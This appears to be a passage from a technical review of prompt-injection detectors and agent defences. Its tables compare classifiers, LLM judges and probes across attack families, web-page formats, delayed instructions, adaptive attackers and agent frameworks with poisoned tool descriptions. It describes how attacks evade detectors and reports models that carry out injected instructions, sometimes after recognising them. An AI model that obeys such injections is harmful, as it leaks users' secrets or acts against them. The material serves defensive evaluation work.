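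| Training data | Result if source shortcuts are the cause | Result if form is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, source reveals the label | Poor | Poor |
| Prompts, source doesn't reveal the label | Good | Poor |
| Tool outputs, source reveals the label | Poor | Good |
| Tool outputs, source doesn't reveal the label | Good | Good |

The results in the middle two rows would separate the two causes. If both detectors did poorly there and only the last one did well, both causes would be at work. The experiment would need several base models and several sets of attacks, because Fomin's four models behaved so differently on InjecAgent.

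None of these studies ran this experiment, though each supplies part of the answer. DeFuse did well when a text's source did not indicate its label, but it trained and tested only on ordinary documents, so the form hardly changed. Horizon-Labs did well on tool outputs after training on tool outputs, but Liu didn't examine whether the sources revealed the labels. For the released detectors, form seems the better-supported explanation, because PIGuard did not measurably benefit from having already seen 53 attacks in another form. Fomin's work shows that a detector can use source shortcuts, but not how much they contribute to the gap.

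Training on tool outputs that appear both with and without an attack, as in the last row, should help whichever explanation is right, so a developer can do it without waiting for the experiment.

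## Which attack families are caught and which are missed

Text detectors do best on attacks that contain telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and worst on injections that read like ordinary requests. A detector's overall detection rate therefore depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

The table gives detection rates by attack family from six studies, with the false-positive rate (FPR) in brackets. The last row comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of web pages with injections mostly from live sites.

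| Attack family | Pattern rules | Fine-tuned classifier | LLM judge | Activation probe | Threshold | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit override | 92% (0.9%) | – | – | – | None: a rule matches or it doesn't | *Beyond Pattern Matching* |
| Injection without override words | 35–45% (0.9%) | – | – | – | None | *Beyond Pattern Matching* |
| Jailbreak | – | 48.5% (0.4%) | 60.0% (4.4%) | 71.2% (6.8%) | 0.5 for the probe; not stated for the others | Fomin |
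| Password extraction | – | 100% (0.4%) | 31.8% (4.4%) | 79.2% (6.8%) | As above | Fomin |
| Injection in an email, table or code answer | – | 37.3% (0.4%) | 7.1% (4.4%) | 66.7% (6.8%) | As above | Fomin |
| Injection in a tool output | – | – | 21.5% (4.4%) | 99.2% (6.8%) | As above | Fomin |
| Scam or misinformation in a document | – | 78.3% (14.5%) | 53.3% (0.1%) | – | Set for 1% FPR on other data | Biswas |
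| Order to encode or translate the answer | – | 30.7% (14.5%) | 19.5% (0.1%) | – | Set for 1% FPR on other data | Biswas |
| Irrelevant task | – | 93% for PIGuard, 39% for the next best (1%) | At most 20% (1%) | – | Set for 1% FPR on the test data | Liu |
| Delayed instruction | – | 52.7% (1%) | – | 13.4% (1%) | Set for 1% FPR on the test data | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* |
| Injection in a web page's HTML | – | 98.0% (1.4%) | 96.5% (14.3%) | – | Not stated | Chen and colleagues |

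The classifier is Prompt Guard 2 in every row except the last and the one for irrelevant tasks. The rates in the last row are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rate that Chen and colleagues report.

Cells in the same row share a set of attacks but often not an FPR. In the jailbreak row, the probe caught more than Prompt Guard 2 but raised 17 times as many false alarms. Between rows, the model version, attacks, threshold and benign texts can all differ. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks in Fomin's tests. Its larger version caught 99% in Biswas's tests, which used a different jailbreak collection and a threshold that flagged 16.6% of the benign texts. The FPR for pattern rules comes from NotInject, whose prompts look nothing like the documents used to test whether the rules catch injections.

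### Attacks without telltale words

*Beyond Pattern Matching* evaluates prompt-shield, a detector by the paper's own author, with only its pattern rules switched on. The test used attacks from three public collections, 8,276 in total, and the rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% respectively. Detection rates for each attack family were similar across the collections. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides and 99% of attempts to steal data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections.

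A rule can list most of the phrases that explicitly override earlier instructions, because an attacker has to mention those instructions and can do so in a limited number of ways. An injection that asks an assistant to copy one more person into an email contains no such phrase. Its words also appear in thousands of legitimate emails, so a rule broad enough to match it would flag those too. Writing more rules is therefore unlikely to help much against this kind of injection.

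The rules did far worse on deepset, another public collection, with an F1 of 0.033, which corresponds to catching about one attack in 60. Adding a detector that tolerates synonyms, based on a method biologists developed for comparing gene sequences, raised F1 to 0.378. It also raised the FPR on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%.

The author then combined the rules with this detector and another that looks for abrupt changes in writing style, and ran them on 50 new business documents. The combination caught 22 of the 30 that contained a paraphrased injection, and its F1 implies that it flagged two of the 20 benign ones. By itself, the style detector scored an F1 of zero on these documents, although it had scored a perfect F1 on the author's synthetic test set.

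### Jailbreaks, extraction and indirect injection

Learned detectors miss some attacks because they were built to find something else. Fomin also tested Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content. It caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. An instruction to forward an email doesn't look harmful by itself, so a classifier for harmful content is unlikely to flag it.

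ProtectAI v2, by contrast, caught none of the harmful requests. That isn't a fault, because a harmful request from the user is not a prompt injection. It caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every extraction attempt, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. But it caught only 8% of indirect injections, the family that matters most for an agent that reads tool outputs.

A third detector, by the company Deepset, caught 99.8% of harmful requests, 96.6% of jailbreaks and more than 99.9% of indirect injections. But it also flagged 82.4% of benign texts, so a flag from it is very weak evidence of an attack.

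Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset's detector all caught 100% of the extraction attacks, but they may have been reacting to the system prompt that all these attacks share. The collection has no harmless questions under the same system prompt that would show whether this happened.

Detection rates also vary within attack families, and Fomin found that this variation was larger than the variation between families. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in one collection and 42.8% in another. For jailbreaks, its accuracy was 78.6% on a collection of role-play attacks and 55.8% on a multilingual one. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector with a good score on one set of jailbreaks will catch the next set.

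### Code, contracts and disguised characters

Detection can depend as much on the text around an attack as on the attack itself. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in computer code, although it was nearly perfect in the other domains. Their word-frequency detector caught as many attacks in legal text as elsewhere, but its FPR rose to 25.2% there. Legal drafting is full of obligations and references to earlier provisions, which may explain the false alarms.

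These two failures need different fixes. A coding agent with the first detector would let attacks through, while a law firm's assistant with the second would keep interrupting legitimate work. A score averaged over domains would show a moderate weakness in both detectors, so the operator couldn't tell from it which failure she had.

PIDS-Bench also includes attacks disguised by replacing letters with digits, using look-alike letters from other alphabets, or inserting invisible characters. These disguises can defeat a detector that counts words unless it normalises the text first. A disguise that also confuses the agent poses little threat, but PIDS-Bench doesn't test whether a model could still follow the altered text.

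### What the attacker wants

Liu sorted the BIPIA attacks by goal and set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. Instructions to do an irrelevant task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA material, caught 93% of them. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

Detectors differed widely on the other attack goals. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, for example by making it reply in code or write the text backwards, but only 16% of one group of attacks on programming tasks. The judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% of that group but only 1% of the attacks that change an answer.

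The judge's 1% makes more sense given its prompt, which is a question about actions the user didn't request. An instruction to write the answer backwards involves no extra action, so a literal reading of the question could lead to a "No". Many irrelevant tasks also resemble the ordinary requests between people that the judge is instructed not to flag.

Liu used only one question, but Biswas asked the same model a different one: whether the input contained a prompt injection. With that question, the model caught 19.5% of the attacks that alter the answer's encoding or language. The two tests placed the attacks differently and used different documents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fomin's test of four prompts on one judge is stronger evidence that the question matters. Liu suggests that also asking about changes to the answer might catch more of both families, but nobody has measured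 how many false alarms this would add.

It is unclear whether a detector should flag irrelevant tasks at all. Biswas excluded them from the study, arguing that a detector may be right to give a low score to an instruction such as one to recommend a book. A legitimate email could contain the same sentence, and a detector without access to the user's request can't distinguish the two. The harm is also usually small, so an operator might sensibly accept these misses and use the false-alarm budget to catch attacks that send money or files.

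### Web pages in four views

A browser agent may receive a page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting), as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) or as a screenshot. Chen and colleagues prepared 38,675 attacked pages, and a clean copy of each, in all four formats. They took 32,187 of the injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The attacked and clean copies of a page differ only in the injection, so a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the source.

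The table gives detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and FPR, with the FPR in brackets. BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small classifiers, one for text and one for screenshots, that the researchers trained on other pages from the collection. The rest are general models prompted to act as judges.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
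| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% (1.4%) | 93.8% (7.4%) | 91.9% (5.8%) | 92.8% (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% (14.3%) | 96.7% (15.1%) | 96.1% (13.8%) | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% (4.0%) | 77.6% (3.8%) | 77.4% (4.8%) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2% (45.9%) | 88.0% (33.3%) | 90.1% (26.4%) | 83.2% (28.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8% (48.4%) | 72.2% (28.8%) | 90.0% (39.5%) | 25.0% (6.7%) |

Even with the strongest judges, there is a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught nearly every attack but flagged about one in seven clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged few clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks.

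The view also affected some families more than others. In Markdown, detection rates fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that claim a new role for the model, override its preferences or advertise a tool, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Every view included the full text of the injection, so the drop must come from the surrounding content. HTML markup may show that a passage is hidden or oddly placed, which helps when the wording alone isn't suspicious.

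Running a detector on several views catches more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% in its best view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. But false alarms also accumulate. The model's false positive rate was 35% on the accessibility tree alone, so the combined rate is at least that high.

Language may also affect detection. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The switch in language might lead a detector to flag the injection, or the detector might do worse on the page because it handles the page's language less well.

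Chen and colleagues also record 18 placements on the page. Placement may not matter if a detector reads the whole text in small pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested DeFuse, which scores overlapping windows of 15 words, with delayed instructions at five different points in 100-word documents, and it performed almost identically at each. A detector that cuts off long inputs could miss instructions in the part it doesn't read.

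These rates probably overstate how well the detectors work. An existing classifier or a list of text patterns had already flagged the candidate pages, and an injection then needed at least four of six votes from three language models to enter the collection. The collection therefore lacks injections subtle enough to escape all of these checks. GPT-5.5, one of the voting models, was also one of the detectors tested.

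### When a judge refuses to answer

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages, depending on the view. On the HTML pages it classified, its false positive rate was 6.5%. When Chen and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, the false positive rate was 23.6%.

The two figures together imply that it refused about 18% of clean pages. Since half the pages were clean, it must have refused between 32% and 42% of the attacked ones. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

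The correct FPR depends on what the application does after a refusal. If it blocks the page, the user loses the page as she would in a false alarm, so the correct FPR is 23.6%. If it lets the page through, refusals add no false alarms, but every refused attack becomes a miss. The lower FPR applies in neither case, unless a second detector handles the refused pages.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had fifteen of the models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. A separate detection call can therefore help even when it uses the same model as the agent.

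### Instructions that wait

An injection can tell the model to act later. In the weather example, it might ask for the private file the next time the user mentions travel. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that seven models carried out, on average, 16.5% of such delayed instructions and 2.4% of immediate commands with the same goals.

A detector that reads one message at a time has only one chance to catch this attack, when the forecast arrives. It can see the whole instruction then, including the condition, but not whether the condition will ever be met. The user's later message about travel is harmless, so the detector has nothing to flag, and it doesn't recheck the conversation history, where the instruction now sits. A behaviour monitor might still stop the resulting tool call.

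Released detectors often missed that chance. The paper tested two classifiers and PIShield, an activation probe, on short documents and tool outputs from AgentDojo runs, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Detector | Documents | Tool outputs | Documents, after retraining | Tool outputs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
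| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% | 99.2% | – |

The released detectors rank differently on different kinds of text. PIShield ranked last on documents and first on tool outputs, so a buyer who saw only one of those results would have misjudged it.

Retraining the detectors on delayed instructions greatly improved detection, which suggests that they had missed these attacks for lack of training examples rather than because they could not see the whole conversation. The condition is a clue, since an instruction to wait for some event tends to be long and has a recognisable structure. But the same generator produced the training and test attacks, and according to the paper, the gains hold only for attacks of that kind. When the researchers left one type of goal out of training, the ranking of the detectors reversed.

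### Confident misses

ProtectAI v2, both Prompt Guard 2 models and an LLM judge gave the attacks they missed scores near 0, meaning almost certainly harmless, so having a person review cases with middling scores would catch few of them. Biswas measured this as severity, the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all four detectors, wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

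For the three classifiers, the high severity follows largely from the thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. The thresholds are more informative than the severity, because Biswas had to set them that low to flag even 1% of benign prompts, so missed attacks score much like ordinary text.

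A detector's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the texts with a score of 0.1 are attacks. The usual test sorts texts into bins by score and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of texts in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of attacks in the bin|.

When attacks are rare, even a useless detector can have a low calibration error. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an error of 0.062 on 838 documents carrying scams and misinformation, but only 60 of them contained an attack. A program that gave every document a score of zero would have had an error of 0.072 while catching nothing.

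Biswas therefore also computed the error on the attacks alone, which was 0.907. This shows that attacks get low scores, but not that the scores are poorly calibrated. A program that gave every document a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated and still have an attack-only error of 0.93.

Changing the threshold can't fix this in general. Raising it adds misses, and lowering it also flags benign texts that score as low as the attacks. ProtectAI v2 missed 69.3% of the instructions to encode or translate an answer, even though it also raised many false alarms on the same kind of document. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves the texts in the same order. A new threshold works only where the scores already separate attacks from benign texts well, as the LLM judge's scores did for these attacks.

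The ranking is poor partly because some detectors respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction. When Biswas placed instructions inside ordinary documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave harmful-sounding instructions an average score of 0.072 and harmless-sounding ones 0.005. This fits the table at the start of the section, where the model caught 78.3% of scams and misinformation but 30.7% of instructions about the form of the answer.

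The detectors' confident misses matter because many of the missed attacks work. Biswas ran the injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. On the first, the attacks that ProtectAI v2 had missed succeeded 38% of the time, and those it had caught 46%. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, the missed attacks succeeded more often than the caught ones, at 44% compared with 37%. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so there is no sign that either detector missed only the weak attacks, although a test with 210 injections could have failed to detect a moderate difference.

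Of the attacks that succeeded on the first model, ProtectAI v2 missed 64% and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60%. Some of these attacks would have been harmless. The most reliable attack, which worked every time on both attacked models, made the assistant put emoji in its answer.

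## Attackers who adapt to the detector

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) found that PIGuard cut the average attack success rate by 90% when the attacks were fixed in advance, but made no measurable difference when attackers could revise their attempts after seeing what the agent did.

The first result covers at most natural shift, in which the detector meets attacks that may be new to it but weren't written to evade it. Fomin's tests with whole datasets held out were of this kind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the defence responds to one attempt and revises the next.

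Attacks on real websites keep changing. Chen and colleagues dated the injections in their web-page collection and sorted them by type, placement and goal. They had found 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared by late September 2026. Some of the change may be a response to defences, but the dates don't show why attackers changed their methods.

A detector that copes badly with natural shift will probably do badly against adaptive attackers too, but one that copes well may still fail against them. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 new attacks, giving it a miss rate of 1% in a test of natural shift. An adaptive attacker searches for the one attack that gets through and can then use it every time. Testing on natural shift measures how the detector handles a typical attack, while testing against an adaptive attacker comes closer to measuring the worst case.

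### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo

He and colleagues compared seven existing defences with their own, RETA. They used 420 AgentDojo cases for each of five fixed attacks, but only 40 cases for the six adaptive attacks, because an automated attacker has to run the agent many times per case. The most successful adaptive attack, a genetic search, could make up to 200 attempts per case.

Four of the defences are detectors. Prompt Guard and PIGuard are text classifiers, and DataSentinel uses the secret-word test. MELON runs the agent again without the user's real request and flags the tool output if the agent still makes the same calls. The other defences change the agent or its prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and MetaSecAlign and RETA train the model to resist injections.

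The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attacks, average | Fixed attacks, highest | Adaptive attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 10.3% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
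| DataSentinel | Detector | 23.4% | 33.6% | 27.9% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Detector | 3.9% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt change | 29.1% | 45.7% | 28.3% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt change | 17.1% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trained model | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | Trained model | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all looked strong against fixed attacks, but their highest ASRs against adaptive attacks were 50%, 30% and 25%. The fixed and adaptive columns aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues chose the 40 cases from those in which the undefended agent had already followed a simpler injection. Compared with the undefended agent facing the same type of attack, MELON prevented almost nine in ten successful fixed attacks but only about a third of the adaptive ones.

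On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, no detector did clearly better than having no defence. The average success rate of adaptive attacks ranged from 13.8% to 18.8% across the four detectors, compared with 14.2% for the undefended agent. Against fixed attacks, three of the four detectors had cut the success rate by about two thirds or more.

Prompt Guard probably flagged few of the texts revised in the adaptive attacks, judging by how many user tasks the Qwen agent completed. Under fixed attacks, the agent completed 44.5% of its tasks without a defence and 25.5% with Prompt Guard, presumably because the detector blocked outputs that the agent needed. Under adaptive attacks, it completed almost the same share with Prompt Guard (56.7%) as without a defence (57.5%).

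He et al. argue that detectors fail in this way because they judge text that the attacker can rewrite. RETA instead trains the agent to check whether its next tool call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for RETA comes from small tests by its own developers. Its highest adaptive ASR is 3 out of 40, so the true rate could be about 20%. The interval for PIGuard's 50% is also wide, from roughly 34% to 66%.

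It is also unclear whether PIGuard ran as it would in a typical deployment. Liu estimated that it would block about 60% of AgentDojo tasks at its default threshold, but in this evaluation it didn't reduce the number of attack-free tasks the agent completed. The two evaluations must have set it up differently, and a stricter setup might have been harder to get past.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They still consider detectors a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

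### How persistence adds up

Repeated attempts add up in the same way as repeated false alarms. If each has an independent chance p of succeeding, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a 2% chance per attempt, 35 attempts give the attacker slightly better than even odds, and 100 attempts give 87%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from failures makes better attempts later, which raises the overall chance of success. But failures can have a common cause. A text classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so sending it again gains nothing. An average success rate of 2% could also mean that the attack always works on 2 tasks in 100 and never works on the other 98. Even after a hundred attempts at each task, the attacker would then have succeeded on only 2% of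 the tasks.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of persistence with BrowseSafe-Adapt, an automated attacker. It first tries an injection from their web-page collection unchanged. If that fails, a program identifies which parts of the attacker's goal the agent didn't carry out, a language model reviews the run, and a second language model revises the injection. BrowseSafe-Adapt makes up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and a task counts as a success for the attacker if any attempt works.

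The table compares the results for seven agents with the formula's prediction from the first attempt. The last column covers only attacks in which the agent had to change something besides its answer, such as a file or message.

| Agent's model | First attempt | Formula's prediction for 64 | Actual result within 64 | Actual result, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
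| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The formula's estimate is far too low for Kimi K2 and far too high for Claude Sonnet 5. First-attempt results also rank the agents in the wrong order. Sonnet 5 followed four times as many of the original injections as GPT-5.5, but by the end, attacks had succeeded against it on fewer than half as many tasks. Most of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 only altered its answer, so its 30.7% rate overstates the risk of harmful actions.

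These agents had no separate detector. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using their small text classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, to check every page before the agent read it.

| Attempts allowed | ASR without the detector | ASR with the detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker succeeded on 84.2% of tasks after 64 attempts. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the detector had let the page through. When there was no attack, the detector lowered the agent's task completion rate from 97.9% to 91.2%.

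A limit on attempts would make the detector more useful, but it would have to be very strict, since eight attempts were enough for the attacker to succeed on most tasks. Such a limit is also hard to enforce against indirect injection. A chatbot's operator can suspend a user after repeated alarms, but someone who plants text on web pages has no account to suspend. An agent's operator could block a website after several alarms, but the attacker could move to another site or practise on a private copy of the agent.

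Limiting the attacker's feedback might also help. BrowseSafe-Adapt had a detailed account of each failure, while a stranger who plants text on a page might learn only whether the stolen data arrived. Hiding the detector's score isn't enough, because the genetic search used by He and colleagues worked without it. That search did have access to the agent's full transcript and whether the attack had succeeded. Neither study reduced the feedback while keeping the number of attempts the same, so it is unclear how much limiting feedback would slow an attacker. An attacker with a private copy of the agent and its detector would still have all the feedback.

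### Filtering the output for known secrets

One defence did hold up against a persistent attacker, but its task is much narrower. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker acted as the user, so these were direct injections. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach after each one.

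Output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that compares each reply with the text of the system prompt and blocks the reply if it finds a match. It doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model, because the model has no part in the decision. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. Three of the runs used the filter alone, and the other three combined it with other defences.)

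The defences without an output filter did much worse over long runs. One of them screened incoming messages with text patterns and an LLM classifier, and was the first to allow a nearly complete leak, in round 39. Another defence, which repeated the security rules at the end of the prompt, lasted longer. In a 25-round test it leaked only minor fragments, in 0.4% of attacks, but in a longer run it allowed a nearly complete leak by round 277. A short adaptive test can therefore be misleading, much as a fixed one can.

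The filter may be less effective than its perfect record suggests, because the researchers scored leaks by exact matching, much as the filter does. A reply that disclosed a secret in an altered form could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing of the kind the paper recommends.

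Exact matching also requires the operator to know the secrets in advance, which is feasible for a few passwords or login keys. In the Cursor experiment by Invariant Labs, a similar filter on tool calls might have stopped the login key from reaching the malicious server if the key had been on the filter's list. Such a filter would be much less useful for protecting a mailbox, because adding every email to the list would also stop the assistant from quoting the emails to their owner.

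Unwanted actions are harder still to detect, because they may not reveal any secret. A payment to an attacker looks like any other payment, and the attacker's account number wouldn't be on a list of the operator's secrets. To stop the payment, the operator needs a behaviour monitor with a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

### Whether real attackers try this hard

Researchers give their automated attackers many attempts and a lot of feedback, and real attackers may have much less of both. The best evidence for this objection is that the injections found on real websites are weak. When Chen and colleagues replayed them unchanged, the injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks with any of the seven agents. About 96% of the injections in the whole collection, which includes some from an earlier benchmark, are worded as explicit instructions, and only 1% are classed as stealthy. If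 most attackers never revise the text they post, a detector's results on fixed attacks are a reasonable guide to how it will perform.

However, the collection can't show how common more careful attackers are. It includes only pages that a classifier or a list of text patterns had picked out, so an injection revised until it escaped such checks would probably be missing. Some of the injections may also have been written for other agents, and could have worked better on those.

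A lack of feedback may not hinder attackers much either. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together defeated every defence they faced, even when they had limited information and feedback. The participants had many attempts between them, so the result is weaker evidence about a lone attacker with only a few tries.

Attackers will probably try harder when they have more to gain. An agent that summarises public web pages may mostly read text that nobody wrote to target it. If an agent can move a company's money, an attacker has good reason to try a few dozen times, and the agent's operator shouldn't rely on a detection rate measured with fixed attacks.

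## Detection within deployed defences

Shaikh and Montaruli found from reading the code that agents built on popular frameworks do not deliberately check tool descriptions. The user's main protection against a malicious description is that the model may decline to follow it. They measured this protection by running their 45 attack scenarios against working agents.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

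A framework is a code library that passes calls and results between a model and its tools. The study covers eleven frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's ADK, plus a twelfth setup that uses OpenAI's API without a framework. The researchers ran each setup with 18 models on all 45 scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

In every run, the agent had access to a legitimate server, which offered tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one. The user's request was harmless, and a folder on the machine held a planted secret. The researchers counted an attack as successful if they found signs that it had worked in either the record of the agent's tool calls or the log of a receiving server, which stood in for the attacker's computer.

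Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, an attack success rate (ASR) of 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varies in strength. The receiving server logged a request in 742 runs but received the secret in only 255 of them, or 2.8% of all runs. In another 1,067, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so 2.8% probably understates the danger. However, the 22.9% figure includes runs in which no secret left the machine.

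The choice of model made by far the largest difference.

| Model | ASR | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
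| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models aren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 followed twice as many attacks as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training best explains this, but they note that their scenarios come from published techniques, so some models may have trained on similar attacks. A low rate of followed attacks in their tests applies to fixed attacks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse when Chen and colleagues' automated attacker could revise its attempts.

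Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from following its instructions. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted.

### Two accidental defences

Nine of the twelve setups, including the plain OpenAI interface, had an attack success rate between 23.4% and 26.1%, so most frameworks add no protection on average. The choice of framework can still matter for a particular model, as Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine setups.

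Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because its rule against duplicate tool names ended 250 runs before any input reached the model. Without those runs, its rate is 25.0% (123 of 492), similar to the others' rates.

AG2, a framework for teams of agents, had the lowest rate at 4.6%. The part of AG2 that runs tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request the attacker wanted, and the receiving server never logged one from an AG2 agent. But the models still generated the malicious calls, so a developer who changed how AG2 runs its tools could remove the protection without noticing.

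The smolagents framework erred in the opposite direction, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers suspect that this bypasses safety training based on the usual format.

Other frameworks may have a little accidental protection that the study doesn't show. For five of them, including LangChain and smolagents, the researchers wrote code that merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious tool when two had the same name. The frameworks' own adapters would instead have failed or dropped one of the tools.

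### Weighting detection by harm

Attack success also depended on the type of attack. The table shows eight of the study's 14 classes.

| Attack class | What the attacker manipulates | Runs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | The arguments of a tool call | 208 | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning | The tool's description | 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | A trusted tool's authority | 627 | 25.7% |
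| Annotation injection | The labels attached to a tool | 206 | 24.3% |
| Long-context dilution | The amount of text around the instruction | 207 | 24.2% |
| Memory poisoning | What the agent remembers | 1,025 | 11.5% |
| Authority spoofing | Claims about who issued the instruction | 210 | 3.3% |
| Unicode encoding | Characters that don't show on a screen | 209 | 0.0% |

These rates show how much two scanners with the same overall detection rate can differ in practice. Suppose a tester runs two scanners on 300 attacks, 100 each from the parameter-binding, tool-poisoning and Unicode classes. Each scanner catches 150, so both have a detection rate of 50%.

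| | Unicode caught | Tool poisoning caught | Parameter binding caught | Attacks expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Scanner A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Scanner B | 10 | 50 | 90 | 19 |

With scanner A, the agent receives 50 tool-poisoning and 90 parameter-binding attacks, and 50 × 0.272 + 90 × 0.519 is about 60. With scanner B it receives 50 and 10, for about 19. A tester could report the difference as a weighted detection rate:

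weighted rate = Σ (attacks caught × ASR of their class) / Σ (all attacks × ASR of their class).

This gives 24% for A and 76% for B. The calculation assumes that, within a class, the attacks a scanner misses succeed as often as those it catches. It also treats every success as equally harmful, so a tester who cares more about stolen passwords than altered answers would also need to weight successes by harm.

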